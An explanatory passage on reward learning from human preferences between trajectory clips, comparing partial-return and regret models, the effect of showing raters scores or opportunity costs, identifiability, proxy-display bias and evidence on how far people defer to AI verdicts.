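| Task | Delivery van on a grid | Simulated robot arm opening a window |
| People | 124 raters, plus 55 for early-ending pairs | 5 volunteers |
| Number shown | Score, or opportunity cost with its parts | Total reward in the clip |
| What people learned beforehand | The reward for each event, and all four figures | A task description and a short practice round |
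| Advice about the number | None | Use it when unsure |
| Group without numbers | Yes | No |
| Evidence on conflicts | Plots of all choices | One illustrated case and a general statement |

The advice to treat the number as a tiebreaker could alone explain much of the difference. Volunteers who follow it will consult the number when the clips look equally good, but not when one looks clumsy and the other smooth. The delivery raters had no such advice, so they could use the score to decide every pair.

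The numbers also meant different things to the two groups. For the delivery raters, the score measured the goal they had been given, and they could check it against the clip. The volunteers in the window study saw a total from the simulator's built-in reward, which nobody could calculate by watching. If they cared about graceful movement, the total also left out something they valued. Real raters bring their own standards too, so in this respect the window study is closer to ordinary use.

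Clumsiness may not be the whole explanation. The simulator's reward can reach 10 per step when the window is open and the robot's hand is on the handle, but it is much lower while the window is shut. A clip that begins with the window already open could therefore collect a high total while the arm fumbles at the handle, and a clip in which the arm neatly opens the window from shut could collect less, because many of its steps come before the window is open. A person who prefers the neat opening might be responding to the arm's progress, which total reward does not measure, just as the van's score does not account for where its clip began.

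## Do the changed choices produce a better learned reward?

Making raters' choices fit the preference model is only worthwhile if the algorithm learns a better reward from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by learning reward functions from each group's choices and checking how well the van drove under each one. At almost every training-set size, choices made with a display led to good driving more often than the control group's choices did. For the score display, part of the improvement may come from the clips the raters judged, because the score group saw more of the early-ending pairs, and learning under partial return can go badly wrong without them.

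### From choices to driving

The algorithm considers only reward functions of the same form as the true one, a weighted sum of features such as brick, coins and the destination, so it just has to learn the weights. The training data includes each choice twice, the second time with the clips swapped and the answer reversed, to keep the algorithm from learning a preference for one side of the screen.

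Under the regret model, the algorithm estimates state values from ready-made plans, in this case 70 that Knox and colleagues had prepared for the map. They had removed any plan that was optimal under the true reward.

Value iteration then finds the best way to drive under the learned weights, and the van chooses at random between moves that tie. The researchers score this driving with the true reward and average the total over all the cells where the van can start. They convert the average to a scale on which random driving gets 0 and the best possible driving gets 1:

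$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\bar V_{\text{learned}} - \bar V_{\text{random}}}{\bar V_{\text{best}} - \bar V_{\text{random}}}$$

A score above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. If random driving earned −100 on average and the best driving earned 40 (invented figures), the van would need to earn more than 26.

A van with a badly learned reward may never end the episode. To keep its total from falling without limit, the researchers apply a discount factor of 0.999 when they compute and score the driving. A van that loses 1 per move forever therefore scores −1,000, while the discount barely changes the score of a van that delivers promptly.

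The researchers randomly cut each group's dataset to 1,793 choices, the number in the control group's, so that all groups could be compared at the same size. They then split each dataset into equal training sets and learned a separate reward from each set. Splitting a dataset into ten parts, for example, would give training sets of about 179 choices. They repeated the split with ten random seeds and reported, for each training set size, the percentage of sets that led to near-optimal driving.

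### What happened with each display

When the algorithm assumed partial return, the score group's choices led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's at every training-set size except the largest, where the two groups did equally well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report a similar pattern for the opportunity cost group when the algorithm assumed regret.

The control group probably caught up because there was no room left to improve. In the 2022 study, about 180 choices from people who saw no numbers were enough for near-optimal driving under either model. On this map, then, a display mainly reduces the number of choices the algorithm needs, which could still be valuable where human answers are expensive.

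The researchers judged these results by looking at the curves and did not run a significance test. A simple test would have been misleading because the 100 training sets, from ten parts and ten seeds, all come from reshuffling the same 1,793 choices by a few dozen people.

### Two rewards, the same choices

Suppose a second reward function adds 2 to every reward in the delivery task. A move on white road then earns 1 instead of −1, and reaching the destination earns 52 instead of 50. Four invented clips show what this does to the scores:

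| Clip | Score under the true reward | Score with 2 added to every reward |
|---|---|---|
| D: three white cells | −3 | 3 |
| E: two white cells and a coin | −2 | 4 |
| F: two white cells, then the destination | 48 | 54 |
| G: the destination in one move | 50 | 52 |

Clip E's return is 1 higher than clip D's under both functions, so under the partial return model a rater picks E with probability 0.73 in either case. For any two three-move clips, the choice probabilities are the same under both functions, because changing the function adds exactly 6 to each clip's return. The algorithm therefore can't learn which function is right from such choices, however many it has.

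Under the true reward, however, the van should deliver, while with 2 added to the reward for each move, it does best to avoid the destination and drive around forever, because every move on white road then earns at least 1. Even with a discount factor of 0.999, an endless drive at 1 per move is worth 1,000, compared with 52 for delivering. The example follows one from Knox and colleagues, in which a penalty of 1 per step becomes a reward of 1 per step.

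In general, if $c$ is the constant added to every reward and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of moves in the two clips, the gap in score becomes

$$\Sigma_{\sigma_1}(r + c) - \Sigma_{\sigma_2}(r + c) = \Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r + c\,(n_1 - n_2)$$

The last term disappears when both clips have the same number of moves, but it remains for clips F and G because F has three moves and G has one. Under the true reward, G leads by 2 and a rater picks it with probability 0.88. With 2 added to the reward for each move, F leads by 2 and the probability of picking G drops to 0.12. A few answers to pairs like this would usually rule out the wrong function.

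Knox and colleagues built many of their extra pairs in this way. They took a clip that ended at the destination or a sheep and paired it with a version that started one or two moves further along the same path. They also paired clips that ended at the destination or a sheep with clips that reached neither.

The early-ending pairs in the display experiment had the same effect. After the cut to equal size, the control group's data still contained all 375 of its early-ending pairs, while the score group's would have contained about 830. A training set of 18 choices would then include about four such pairs for the control group and eight for the score group. The score group's data could therefore have produced a better reward even if the display hadn't changed any answers. Learning the reward again from equal numbers of early-ending pairs in each group would separate the effect of having more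 of these pairs from the effect of changed answers.

The concern is smaller for the opportunity cost group, which had about 730 of these pairs, because the regret model doesn't depend on them. Adding 2 to every reward changes which moves are best, so it changes the regrets and the choices the model predicts, even for clips of equal length.

### What can perfect raters reveal?

The property that partial return lacks here is called identifiability. Knox and colleagues imagine raters who follow a preference model and compare every possible pair of clips of a given length infinitely many times. The model is identifiable if every reward function that best explains those choices has the same best policies as the true reward. The reward functions may still differ, for example in scale.

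They prove that regret passes this test. The choices show which clips rank highest. These clips have zero regret, so they show the best moves in every state. Any reward function that reproduces all the choices must therefore make those same moves the best ones.

Partial return fails in tasks that can end at different times, because of the added constant. It also depends on raters making mistakes, which the display is supposed to prevent. Suppose the van can end the episode with one move that scores −3, or with two moves that have equal scores. The longer way is better if each of its moves scores −1, for a total of −2, but worse if each scores −2, for a total of −4. Raters who compare single moves by score and make no mistakes will prefer a move from the longer way to the −3 move in both cases, so their answers can't be used to tell which way is better.

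Raters who make mistakes at the rate the logistic rule predicts would pick the move with the smaller penalty 88% of the time if that penalty is 1 and 73% if it is 2. The algorithm could infer the penalty from that difference. A score display that eliminated every mistake would remove this information, although the one in the experiment fell far short of that. Raters who chose by regret would reverse their choice between the two cases, so the algorithm could tell the cases apart even if the raters made no mistakes.

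### Raters who followed the score and a reward that failed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues encountered the identifiability problem with real people. In a separate experiment, they taught raters to prefer the clip with the higher score, and these raters then followed the score about as often as those who had seen it on screen. Yet when the algorithm assumed partial return, it often failed to learn near-optimal driving from their choices. It also often failed with the choices of a control group that had not been taught this, but it did worse with those of the taught raters.

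All the groups in this experiment judged the same 500 pairs, so differences in the pairs can't explain the gap between the groups. In most pairs, both clips consisted of three random moves. Only 72 pairs had a clip that ended early. The researchers used random moves to imitate ordinary data collection, whereas in the display experiment they had selected pairs with partial return's weakness in mind.

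They suspected that the data lacked certain pairs in which one clip ends early, and tested this by adding 50 such pairs to each group's data. In each pair, one clip reached the destination in fewer than three moves and the other was still going after three. A computer answered these pairs using the partial return model and the true reward. With the pairs included, the algorithm learned near-optimal driving under partial return more often for every group and every training-set size. The results under regret hardly changed, as the theory predicts.

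This is good evidence that the original pairs were part of the problem. It is weaker evidence for a remedy, because the 50 answers came from the true reward, which nobody has in real use, and they made up roughly a tenth of the enlarged dataset. A designer would have to show such pairs to people, who might not give the same answers. For this kind of pair they probably would, since most people would prefer the van that delivers.

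The reverse mismatch occurred in two other experiments. Attempts to influence raters towards regret did not measurably increase their conformance, but the rewards learned from their choices still produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's. These groups had only nine or ten raters, so this may be due to chance. If so, chance could also explain some of the gaps between the curves in the display experiment, although its groups were larger.

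### Reading regret as reward

A designer might show the opportunity cost but keep an algorithm that assumes people choose by partial return. If the learned function can score each move separately, the algorithm learns the optimal advantage (negated regret) and treats it as reward, as described earlier.

Knox and colleagues (2023) show that this mistake can even help. With the optimal advantage as its reward, an agent learns immediately whether a move was good, instead of finding out many moves later. In 100 small tasks, agents using Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, needed less practice with the optimal advantage than with the true reward. This was also true when the algorithm had estimated the advantage from 100,000 simulated choices.

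The added constant again causes trouble, because it can change a loop's total from negative to positive. On white road, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2. If the algorithm estimates every advantage 1.5 too high, these moves score 1.5 and −0.5. A trip of one cell away and back then scores 1, so a van that maximises its total will repeat it for ever.

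The same estimates would work if the van made the highest-scoring move in each cell. It would compare 1.5 with −0.5 and head for the destination, whatever the constant. Knox and colleagues recommend using the function this way when choices do follow regret, since it also removes the need to plan ahead.

In 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, simulated raters chose by regret, and the agent either maximised its total score or just took the highest-scoring move. The two methods did equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, two facts were enough to predict which method would do better: whether the best loop had a positive or negative total score, and whether the best policy for the task ended the episode.

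One partial remedy is to treat a finished episode as if it continued in place with a reward of 0 per move. Clips that end early then include moves with a known reward of 0, which helps to determine the constant. In tests on 30 grid tasks, this greatly improved the behaviour of agents that treated the advantage as reward. It also moved the best score in each state closer to the correct value of 0, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that the learned function can still push an agent towards ending the episode, or towards avoiding its end, for no good reason.

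In the training experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the algorithm that assumed partial return learned good rewards from raters trained to follow regret, even though it often failed with raters trained to follow the score. They suggest that the optimal advantage may explain this odd result. It can't be the whole explanation, because their learned reward is a weighted sum of features such as road surface and coins. Two moves on plain white road therefore get the same reward whichever way the van is heading, while the optimal advantage would have to depend on the direction.

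### Which number should a designer show?

Simulations suggest what either display could achieve if raters followed it as the preference model assumes. Knox and colleagues generated 100 random variants of the delivery task and had a computer choose between clips by score or by regret. The algorithm then learned from each set of choices using the matching preference model.

| Number of choices | Tasks with near-optimal driving, score | Tasks with near-optimal driving, regret |
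|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 51 |
| 10 | 52 | 66 |
| 30 | 73 | 83 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 |
| 300 | 86 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 95 |
| 3,000 | 91 | 96 |

Choices based on regret do better than choices based on score at every dataset size, and 100 of them do as well as 1,000 based on score. This favours showing people the opportunity cost, provided that the algorithm also assumes regret and the designer can handle the extra computation.

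If the algorithm assumes partial return, the choice of what to show raters depends on where the agent will work. Opportunity cost is still a reasonable choice if the agent will stay on one map, especially if it takes the highest-scoring move in each state. If the destination may change, the score is the better choice because a flexible function learned from regret-based choices may not fit the new destination. Raters must then also judge enough pairs in which the clips end at different times.

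## Why does showing reward or regret presuppose the reward being learned?

Showing a clip's true reward requires the reward function, but people compare clips because nobody has been able to write that function down. In ordinary use, the display therefore depends on the same function that the comparisons are meant to produce.

If the reward function were available, the raters would be unnecessary. A program that can print −3 beside one clip and −1 beside another can also pick the clip with the higher number, for any number of pairs. It would follow the numbers more reliably than people do, since about a quarter of the choices in the display experiment did not match the figure on the screen. In their main simulations, Cao and colleagues replace the person with such a program, a "scripted teacher" with access to the true reward. On the robot-arm tasks, it labels 50 pairs every 5,000 training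 steps. This is a convenient way to test a learning algorithm, but there would be no reason to do it outside a test, because the agent could train on the reward function directly.

A rater who always follows the display adds no information to what the program already has. Suppose one rater values a coin at 1 and another values it at 3. If both follow a score that counts each coin as 1, they give identical answers, and no algorithm can tell from those answers that the second rater cares more about coins. For both raters, the learned reward will be the one used to compute the display.

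Showing regret also requires an optimal plan under the true reward, and the designer wanted the reward function in order to find a good plan. Software that can show the opportunity cost of any move in any state can already drive the van perfectly by always choosing a move whose opportunity cost is 0.

### What a proof of concept can establish

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling the display a "proof of concept" and the knowledge it requires "untenable in real-world preference elicitation". They ran the experiment anyway to show how far an interface can influence people's choices, and how well reward learning works when raters have all the information that the preference model assumes they have. They present their other two methods, training raters and rewording the question, as the ones to use in practice.

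This defence is fair because the learning algorithm received only the raters' choices, never the true reward, so the experiment could have failed. Raters might have ignored the figures, or their changed choices might not have improved the driving. The result gives some reason to look for a usable method that has the same effect.

The experiment can't show whose values the choices expressed, because the researchers had taught the raters the same reward function that they used to compute the display. A rater who copied the number would have made the same choices as one who was prompted by it to add up the rewards she had learned. Copying would be harmless in the experiment, where the number was correct by design, but in real use it would replace the rater's values, which the researchers want to leave unchanged, with the programmer's.

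### A rough reward on the screen

A designer without the true reward might show a proxy, an approximation that is easy to obtain. Cao and colleagues use three kinds: simple rules such as the distance between a robot's hand and an object, code that GPT-5 wrote from a description of the task, and functions estimated from demonstrations. The designer would hope that a roughly correct score still nudges raters towards the preference model, and that the raters' own judgement corrects the score's mistakes.

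A simple model shows how much correction to expect. It is an original illustration, not a published result. Let $r$ be the rater's own reward function and $d$ the one behind the display. Under the partial return model, the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the probability of picking the first clip divided by the probability of picking the second) equal the gap in score. Now let the rater put a weight $w$, between 0 and 1, on the displayed gap and the rest on her own:

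$$\log\frac{P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)}{P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)} = w\,\big(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} d - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} d\big) + (1-w)\,\big(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r\big)$$

Scores are sums, so the right-hand side is also the gap in score under a single blended reward function, $m = w\,d + (1-w)\,r$. An algorithm that assumes partial return and has unlimited answers to sufficiently varied pairs will learn exactly this blend. Its error is

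$$m - r = w\,(d - r)$$

If the rater values a coin at 1, the display assigns it 3, and $w$ is 0.5, the algorithm learns a coin weight of 2. Collecting more answers only reduces the algorithm's uncertainty around this wrong value, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of answers.

An error of this size can make the van shuttle between coins forever instead of delivering. In the worked example with clips A and B, each move between the two neighbouring coins has a true reward of exactly 0. With a coin weight of 2, each of these moves earns 1, so at a discount factor of 0.999 shuttling forever is worth about 1,000, while delivering is worth at most 50. Even a $w$ of 0.03 would be enough, because each move would then earn 0.06 and shuttling forever would be worth 60. The example is unusually sensitive to errors because the true reward for those moves is exactly 0, but the delivery task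 does have this property.

An opportunity-cost display fails sooner. With a coin weight of 3, driving onto a coin earns 2 and driving off it onto white road loses 1, so the van can gain 1 every two moves indefinitely. The delivery study doesn't discount, so the "best possible score from start" would be infinite and the screen couldn't show it. With mild discounting the score would be finite, but the display would make nearly every delivery look like a large mistake.

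So far the model shows only the cost of a proxy. It assumes that raters already choose by partial return, in which case plain clips would do and no display is needed. Real raters also care about where the van ends up. If their own judgement follows regret instead, the log-odds become

$$\underbrace{\big(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r\big)}_{\text{what the algorithm assumes}} + (1-w)\underbrace{\big(\Delta V_1 - \Delta V_2\big)}_{\text{change in state value}} + w\,\underbrace{\big[\big(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} d - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} d\big) - \big(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r\big)\big]}_{\text{error of the proxy}}$$

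Showing the score removes a share $w$ of the raters' mismatch with the preference model but adds the same share of the proxy's error. In the delivery experiment that error was 0, so following the score could only bring raters closer to the preference model. With a proxy, whether showing the score helps depends on how wrong the proxy is, which the designer doesn't know.

A designer who knew $w$ could undo the bias by computing $r = (m - w\,d)/(1-w)$. The designer could find $w$ by showing different proxies to different groups. Suppose the algorithm learns a coin weight of 2 from a group that sees a weight of 3, and a weight of 3 from a group that sees 5. The learned weight has moved half as far as the displayed one, so $w$ is 0.5 and the raters' own coin weight is 1. But the correction divides by $1-w$, so it magnifies errors when $w$ is close to 1. At a $w$ of 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the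 learned weight becomes an error of 1 in the corrected weight.

A proxy does less damage inside the learning algorithm than on the rater's screen. A rater who doesn't see the proxy answers independently of it, so the answers can reveal its mistakes. Cao and colleagues, who use a proxy inside the algorithm, report that their method can handle even one whose meaning they had reversed. If the proxy were shown on the screen, a reversed coin weight of −1 and a $w$ of 0.5 would give a learned weight of 0, as if the rater didn't care about coins.

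### The latest learned reward on the screen

A designer could also start with a rough proxy and replace it after each round of comparisons with the reward learned so far. If each round uses only new answers, the error shrinks by a factor of $w$ every time:

$$m_{k+1} - r = w\,(m_k - r)$$

When $w$ is 0.5, four rounds remove more than 90% of the original error. When $w$ is 0.9, removing 90% takes 22 rounds. When $w$ is 1, the raters repeat what the display shows, so the algorithm learns nothing from them however many rounds there are.

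Discarding old answers wastes data, and many algorithms keep them. The algorithm that Cao and colleagues describe stores every answer and keeps training on all of them. Answers from the early rounds, when the display was at its worst, therefore continue to influence the learned reward. If every round has the same number of answers and the learned reward is roughly the average of what each round alone would give, the error after round $k$ is $(k-1+w)/k$ times the error before it.

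| Weight on the display | Answers used | Error left after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | New only | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.5 | All | 50% | 38% | 31% |
| 0.9 | New only | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 0.9 | All | 90% | 86% | 83% |
| 1 | Either | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The designer would have trouble noticing that the displayed reward is wrong. They would naturally compare it with the reward inferred from new answers, but raters who saw the display have already moved towards it, so the comparison shows only a share $1-w$ of the real error. If the displayed coin weight is 3, the true weight is 1 and $w$ is 0.9, the weight inferred from the new answers is 2.8, and the error appears to be 0.2 instead of 2.

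### Where the model breaks down

A constant $w$ is convenient but probably unrealistic. Raters may look at the number only when the clips seem about equally good, as the volunteers in the robot-arm study could do under their instructions. They would then judge clear pairs, such as a delivery against a collision with a sheep, for themselves. But close pairs determine the exact weights. Under the true reward, a coin exactly makes up for driving on brick instead of white road, so a clip with a coin on a brick cell ties with an equally long clip on plain white road. A display with a coin weight of 3 puts the first clip ahead by 2. A rater who defers to the display here values the coin by the proxy instead of the true reward. The size of the bias then depends on how many close pairs the designer includes, and collecting more answers of the same kind still doesn't remove it.

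Trust may also depend on the size of the error. People who see an absurd number may stop looking at the display, which would make large errors less dangerous than small, plausible ones. Others may deliberately answer against the error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement because they knew that their answers would train a system. A rater who sees that the learned reward overvalues coins might vote against coins more often than she otherwise would. This amounts to a negative $w$, and if it were mild, the error would shrink and change sign each round. A display could also change what people value, so that $r$ itself drifts towards $d$. No correction based on their later answers could then recover their original values.

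### How far do people follow a displayed verdict?

Two controlled experiments from 2025 measured how much people follow a model's judgement when they can see it. Both used text rather than trajectories, so they can only suggest how large $w$ might be.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label excerpts from recorded community conversations, mainly discussions in New York about health and vaccination. The task had no single correct answer. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. A control group saw only the excerpt. Other groups also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form.

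Majorities agreed with 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when people couldn't see them, and with 81% to 87%, depending on the format, when they could. If a fixed share of the majority labels had copied GPT-4 and the rest had matched the control group, that share would be roughly 70% to 80%. This may overstate how often individuals copied GPT-4, because a modest shift in each person's answers can change the result of many three-to-two votes. Unanimous agreement with the suggestions, which doesn't depend on narrow majorities, also rose, from 8% to between 28% and 38%.

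The same experiment shows the flawed check from the previous section. The researchers graded GPT-4 against the majority labels with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. One label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19. The task has no answer key, so some of the change could be people noticing things they had missed. A designer with only the second set of labels would see that the model agreed well with people, but couldn't tell how much of the agreement the model had caused.

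With an answer key, researchers can tell helpful influence from harmful influence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an answer key in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study in which people checked facts in sentences written by the company's Gemini model. An AI assistant had researched each sentence. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its work: search results, selected quotations, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. One group saw none of it. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was at most 62%. The assistant was right on only about 60% of these.

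When the assistant was wrong, people who saw nothing from it were right 61.5% of the time. Seeing its verdict with the evidence and reasoning lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.768, which would reduce accuracy from 61.5% to about 43%. Seeing the verdict with only a confidence figure lowered the log-odds by 0.356, which would reduce accuracy to about 53%. Accuracy was also lower with the verdict alone, but the drop was not statistically significant. These effects are on the same log-odds scale as the model above, but they don't give a value for $w$, because a verdict of "inaccurate" has no magnitude to compare with the strength of the person's own opinion.

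This happened even though the screen warned people that the assistant could be misleading. In a further test, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on the sentences the assistant had got wrong. Practice didn't help either. In a later round with more experienced people, the full display made answers less accurate on the low-confidence sentences overall.

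Showing people only the selected quotations and search results, without reasoning or a verdict, had a different effect. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, people did about as well as without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Quotations let people judge for themselves. For clips of an agent, the nearest equivalent would be facts about what happened, which also don't require a reward function.

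A printed score is probably closer to a verdict with a confidence figure than to a quotation, since it ranks the clips and gives the size of the difference between them. But fact-checkers know that an answer exists and that the assistant may have found it. A rater asked which path she prefers has less reason to defer, at least if she understands that the question is about her own preference. She could defer less than people did in either experiment, or more if she can't judge the clips by eye.

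Some researchers avoid the problem by asking for a person's judgement before showing them the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling speakers in text, follows this order to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Similarly, in *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people labelled 216 trajectories of computer-using agents as safe or unsafe without seeing the automatic evaluator's verdict. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), annotators first judged trajectories without seeing the automatic verifier's output.

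For reward learning, asking raters both before and after showing them a number would give a direct estimate of $w$. If their first answers imply a coin weight of 1, and their answers after seeing a display that uses a weight of 3 imply 2, they moved halfway to the displayed weight. The estimate might be too low, because people tend to stand by their earlier answers. The first answers would be unaffected by the proxy's errors, but they also wouldn't be pushed towards the preference model, which was the reason for showing a number.

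## Can showing where each clip starts and ends replace a computed value?

In a task without chance, a clip's regret depends on the value of the start state, the reward collected on the way and the value of the end state. A computer needs the reward function to value the two states, but a rater may be able to value them herself because the reward function is her own. An interface could therefore mark where each clip starts and ends and let her judge both states. People who see plain clips already give the end state almost as much weight as regret requires, so the main gain would probably come from drawing attention to the start. But a rater values a state by what she expects to happen next, and she may be wrong about that.

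### What the rater has to see

The earlier example from Knox and colleagues, of a car near a brick wall, shows how much the start and end states can matter. One car speeds at the wall and goes from safety to an imminent crash. The other starts in danger and ends up safe with only a scrape. Suppose, using invented figures, that a crash has a value of −100, a scrape −5 and a safe car 0.

| | Drives at the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
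|---|---|---|
| Start-state value | 0 | −5 |
| Score | 0 | −5 |
| End-state value | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

The first clip's score is 5 higher, but the second clip's regret is 100 lower. A rater who notices that the car in the first clip is about to crash will prefer the second clip without seeing any number.

A picture of the last frame might not be enough, because a car parked in front of the wall would look the same as a moving one. The state includes the car's speed, so the display would need an arrow or a brief animation. On the delivery map, the van's state is just its location, so marking the start and end cells is enough.

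The start and end marks can't replace the clip, because two routes between the same two cells have the same marks even if one crosses brick and earns less reward.

Start and end markers also mislead raters when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option with a reward of 0 and a gamble that wins half the time and otherwise loses 10. A rater who judges each clip by where it ended will rank a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss. She will do this whether a win gives 9 or 11, although the gamble is better on average only if a win gives more than 10. In such tasks, marking the end state pushes raters towards judging clips by the change in expected return instead of by regret.

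### How much do raters already use the two states?

Before the rescaling used earlier, the weights that Knox and colleagues fitted to their raters' choices were −0.18 for the start value, 0.34 for the score and 0.32 for the end value. These original weights convert directly into probabilities. The table below applies them to clips from the earlier examples and compares the results with those for a rater who follows regret, with a weight of 0.34 on all three parts. In clip A, the agent drives three cells towards the destination.

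| Clip A against | Probability of picking A, fitted weights | Probability of picking A, regret |
|---|---|---|
| B: same start, drives away over two coins | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| C: starts closer, wastes two moves | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| F: starts closer, reaches the destination | about 0.2 | 0.50 |

When both clips start in the same cell and neither van arrives, the fitted rater is already almost indistinguishable from one who follows regret. Marking the start and end states would therefore correct little bias, but it could still make her choices less erratic.

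In the comparison with clip C, she gives the van too much credit for starting closer, and marking the start cell might help. In the comparison with clip F, both vans drive perfectly and so have equal regret, but she strongly favours the one she sees arrive. Her end-state weight is only slightly too low, but it multiplies a value of 48, so the shortfall has a large effect. (The probability for this comparison is approximate because the published weights are rounded.) Showing how close van A came to the destination might narrow the gap.

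Other evidence suggests that people consider more than the score, as the control group in the true-reward display experiment did. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* cites Christiano et al. (2017), where reward functions learned under partial return included rewards that people anticipated.

People also seem to endorse counting the value of the end state when someone explains it to them. In the training experiment of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, ten raters learned to go by the score and ten learned to go by the sum of score and end-state value. The raters then said how often they agreed with their rule, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The first group averaged 4.2 and the second 6.3.

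All of these raters knew the delivery task well, so they had a good basis for judging what a cell was worth. The same researchers also taught people on the delivery map and then had them judge clips from an unfamiliar task set in space. On the space task, raters who had to estimate end-state values rated their own ability at 4.6 out of 7, while those who only had to add up the score rated theirs at 6.0. The two groups' ratings had not differed significantly on the delivery map. A mark on the end cell shows people where to look, but they still have to work out what the cell is worth.

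### Mistakes about how the world works

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* illustrates the problem using the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and gets a reward of −1 per step. One clip shows a single step to the left, away from the treasure, and the other shows two steps towards it. A rater who knows that the left edge is a dead end will prefer the second clip, but one who believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will prefer the first. Marking the end cells would not settle their disagreement, because they have the same goal but different beliefs about what happens at the left edge.

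If an algorithm assumes that raters choose by regret, and correctly models the edge as closed, it can fit the mistaken rater's choice only by assigning a large reward to moving left. The robot then learns to push against the wall.

The paper's remedy is to let the algorithm learn the rater's expectations separately from her rewards. It assumes that she compares bootstrapped returns:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[\left(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r + V(s_n^1)\right) - \left(\Sigma_{\sigma_2} r + V(s_n^2)\right)\right]}}$$

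The algorithm fits both the reward $r$ and her value estimates $V$ to her choices. The mistaken belief shows up as a high value for the left edge, and the reward stays correct. The designer can then discard $V$ and plan with the learned reward and the true rules.

The rater's choices contain enough information to separate $r$ from $V$. If both clips end in the same state, $V$ cancels and her choice depends only on rewards. Her choices between clips with different end states then reveal $V$. The paper proves that this works if some reward function fits her preferences over endless futures and she judges every clip by the same consistent picture of how things would continue. In that picture, the starting point must make no difference in the very long run. Under these conditions, if $r$ and $V$ together reproduce all her preferences, $r$ ranks endless futures as she does.

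Chess shows why reward and value should be kept separate. A player may usually prefer clips in which the opponent loses the queen, because she expects the capture to lead to a win. The capture should raise the value of the position but add nothing to the reward. Otherwise, the agent will try to capture queens even when doing so doesn't help it win. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has since adopted the same model of choice.

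The method needs a lot of data. The paper's test used two simulated raters on a five-by-five grid, who both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner. One believed that the walls were solid, and the other believed that the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both, but it took about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test excluded pairs of clips that ended in the same cell and learned a separate number for every cell, both of which made learning harder. Learning was even slower when the researchers multiplied the raters' state values by 2, 4 or 8, and faster when all the clips ended in the same cell. No people took part, so the test shows that the algorithm can recover a reward from raters who fit the model, but not that real raters fit it.

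One reason to doubt that people choose by bootstrapped return is that it leaves out the start state, which the delivery raters gave some weight. The paper shows that if people choose by regret and have mistaken beliefs, learning with bootstrapped return no longer recovers a reliable reward. A display that draws attention to the start could therefore make this algorithm perform worse. The simplest solution is to pair clips that start in the same state. The paper also suggests adding a term for the start state to the model.

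### Mistakes about what the agent can do

A rater can know every rule of the task and still misjudge an end state, because its value also depends on how well the agent will act from there. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a direct road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road well away from the cliff. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a driver who makes mistakes may go over the edge.

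They propose a preference model in which the rater imagines the agent following some policy $\pi$, which need not be optimal. She scores each action by its advantage $A^\pi$, which is how much better or worse it is than what the imagined agent would do on average. In an undiscounted task without chance, the values in between cancel just as they do for regret:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = \Sigma_\sigma r + V^{\pi}(s_n) - V^{\pi}(s_0)$$

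The start and end states still matter in the same way, but their values now depend on the driver the rater has in mind. The car-and-wall example already involves a belief about the driver. Knox and colleagues label the start of the escape "crash likely" and say that the car's state value improves greatly. With the invented figures above, the optimal value improves by only 5, because an ideal driver would certainly escape. But if the rater thinks an ordinary driver would crash 80% of the time and otherwise escape with a scrape, the start has a value of −81 for her, and the improvement is 81.

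A wrong belief about what the agent will do after a clip ends can also reverse a rater's choice. In a small task from Dandekar and colleagues, a safe first move leads to a reward of 0, and a risky one leads to a state where the agent chooses between winning 10 and losing 10. The clips show only the first move. A rater who assumes a perfect agent values the risky state at 10 and prefers the risky move. If the agent will pick the losing action 60% of the time, that state is worth −2 on average, and she should have preferred the safe move. The end state on the screen looks the same whichever belief the rater holds.

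Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should hold whatever belief leads to the best agent after training, which is often not a belief in perfect play. They also bound the harm from a mistake. If a rater's value for one action in one state is off by $\delta$, then

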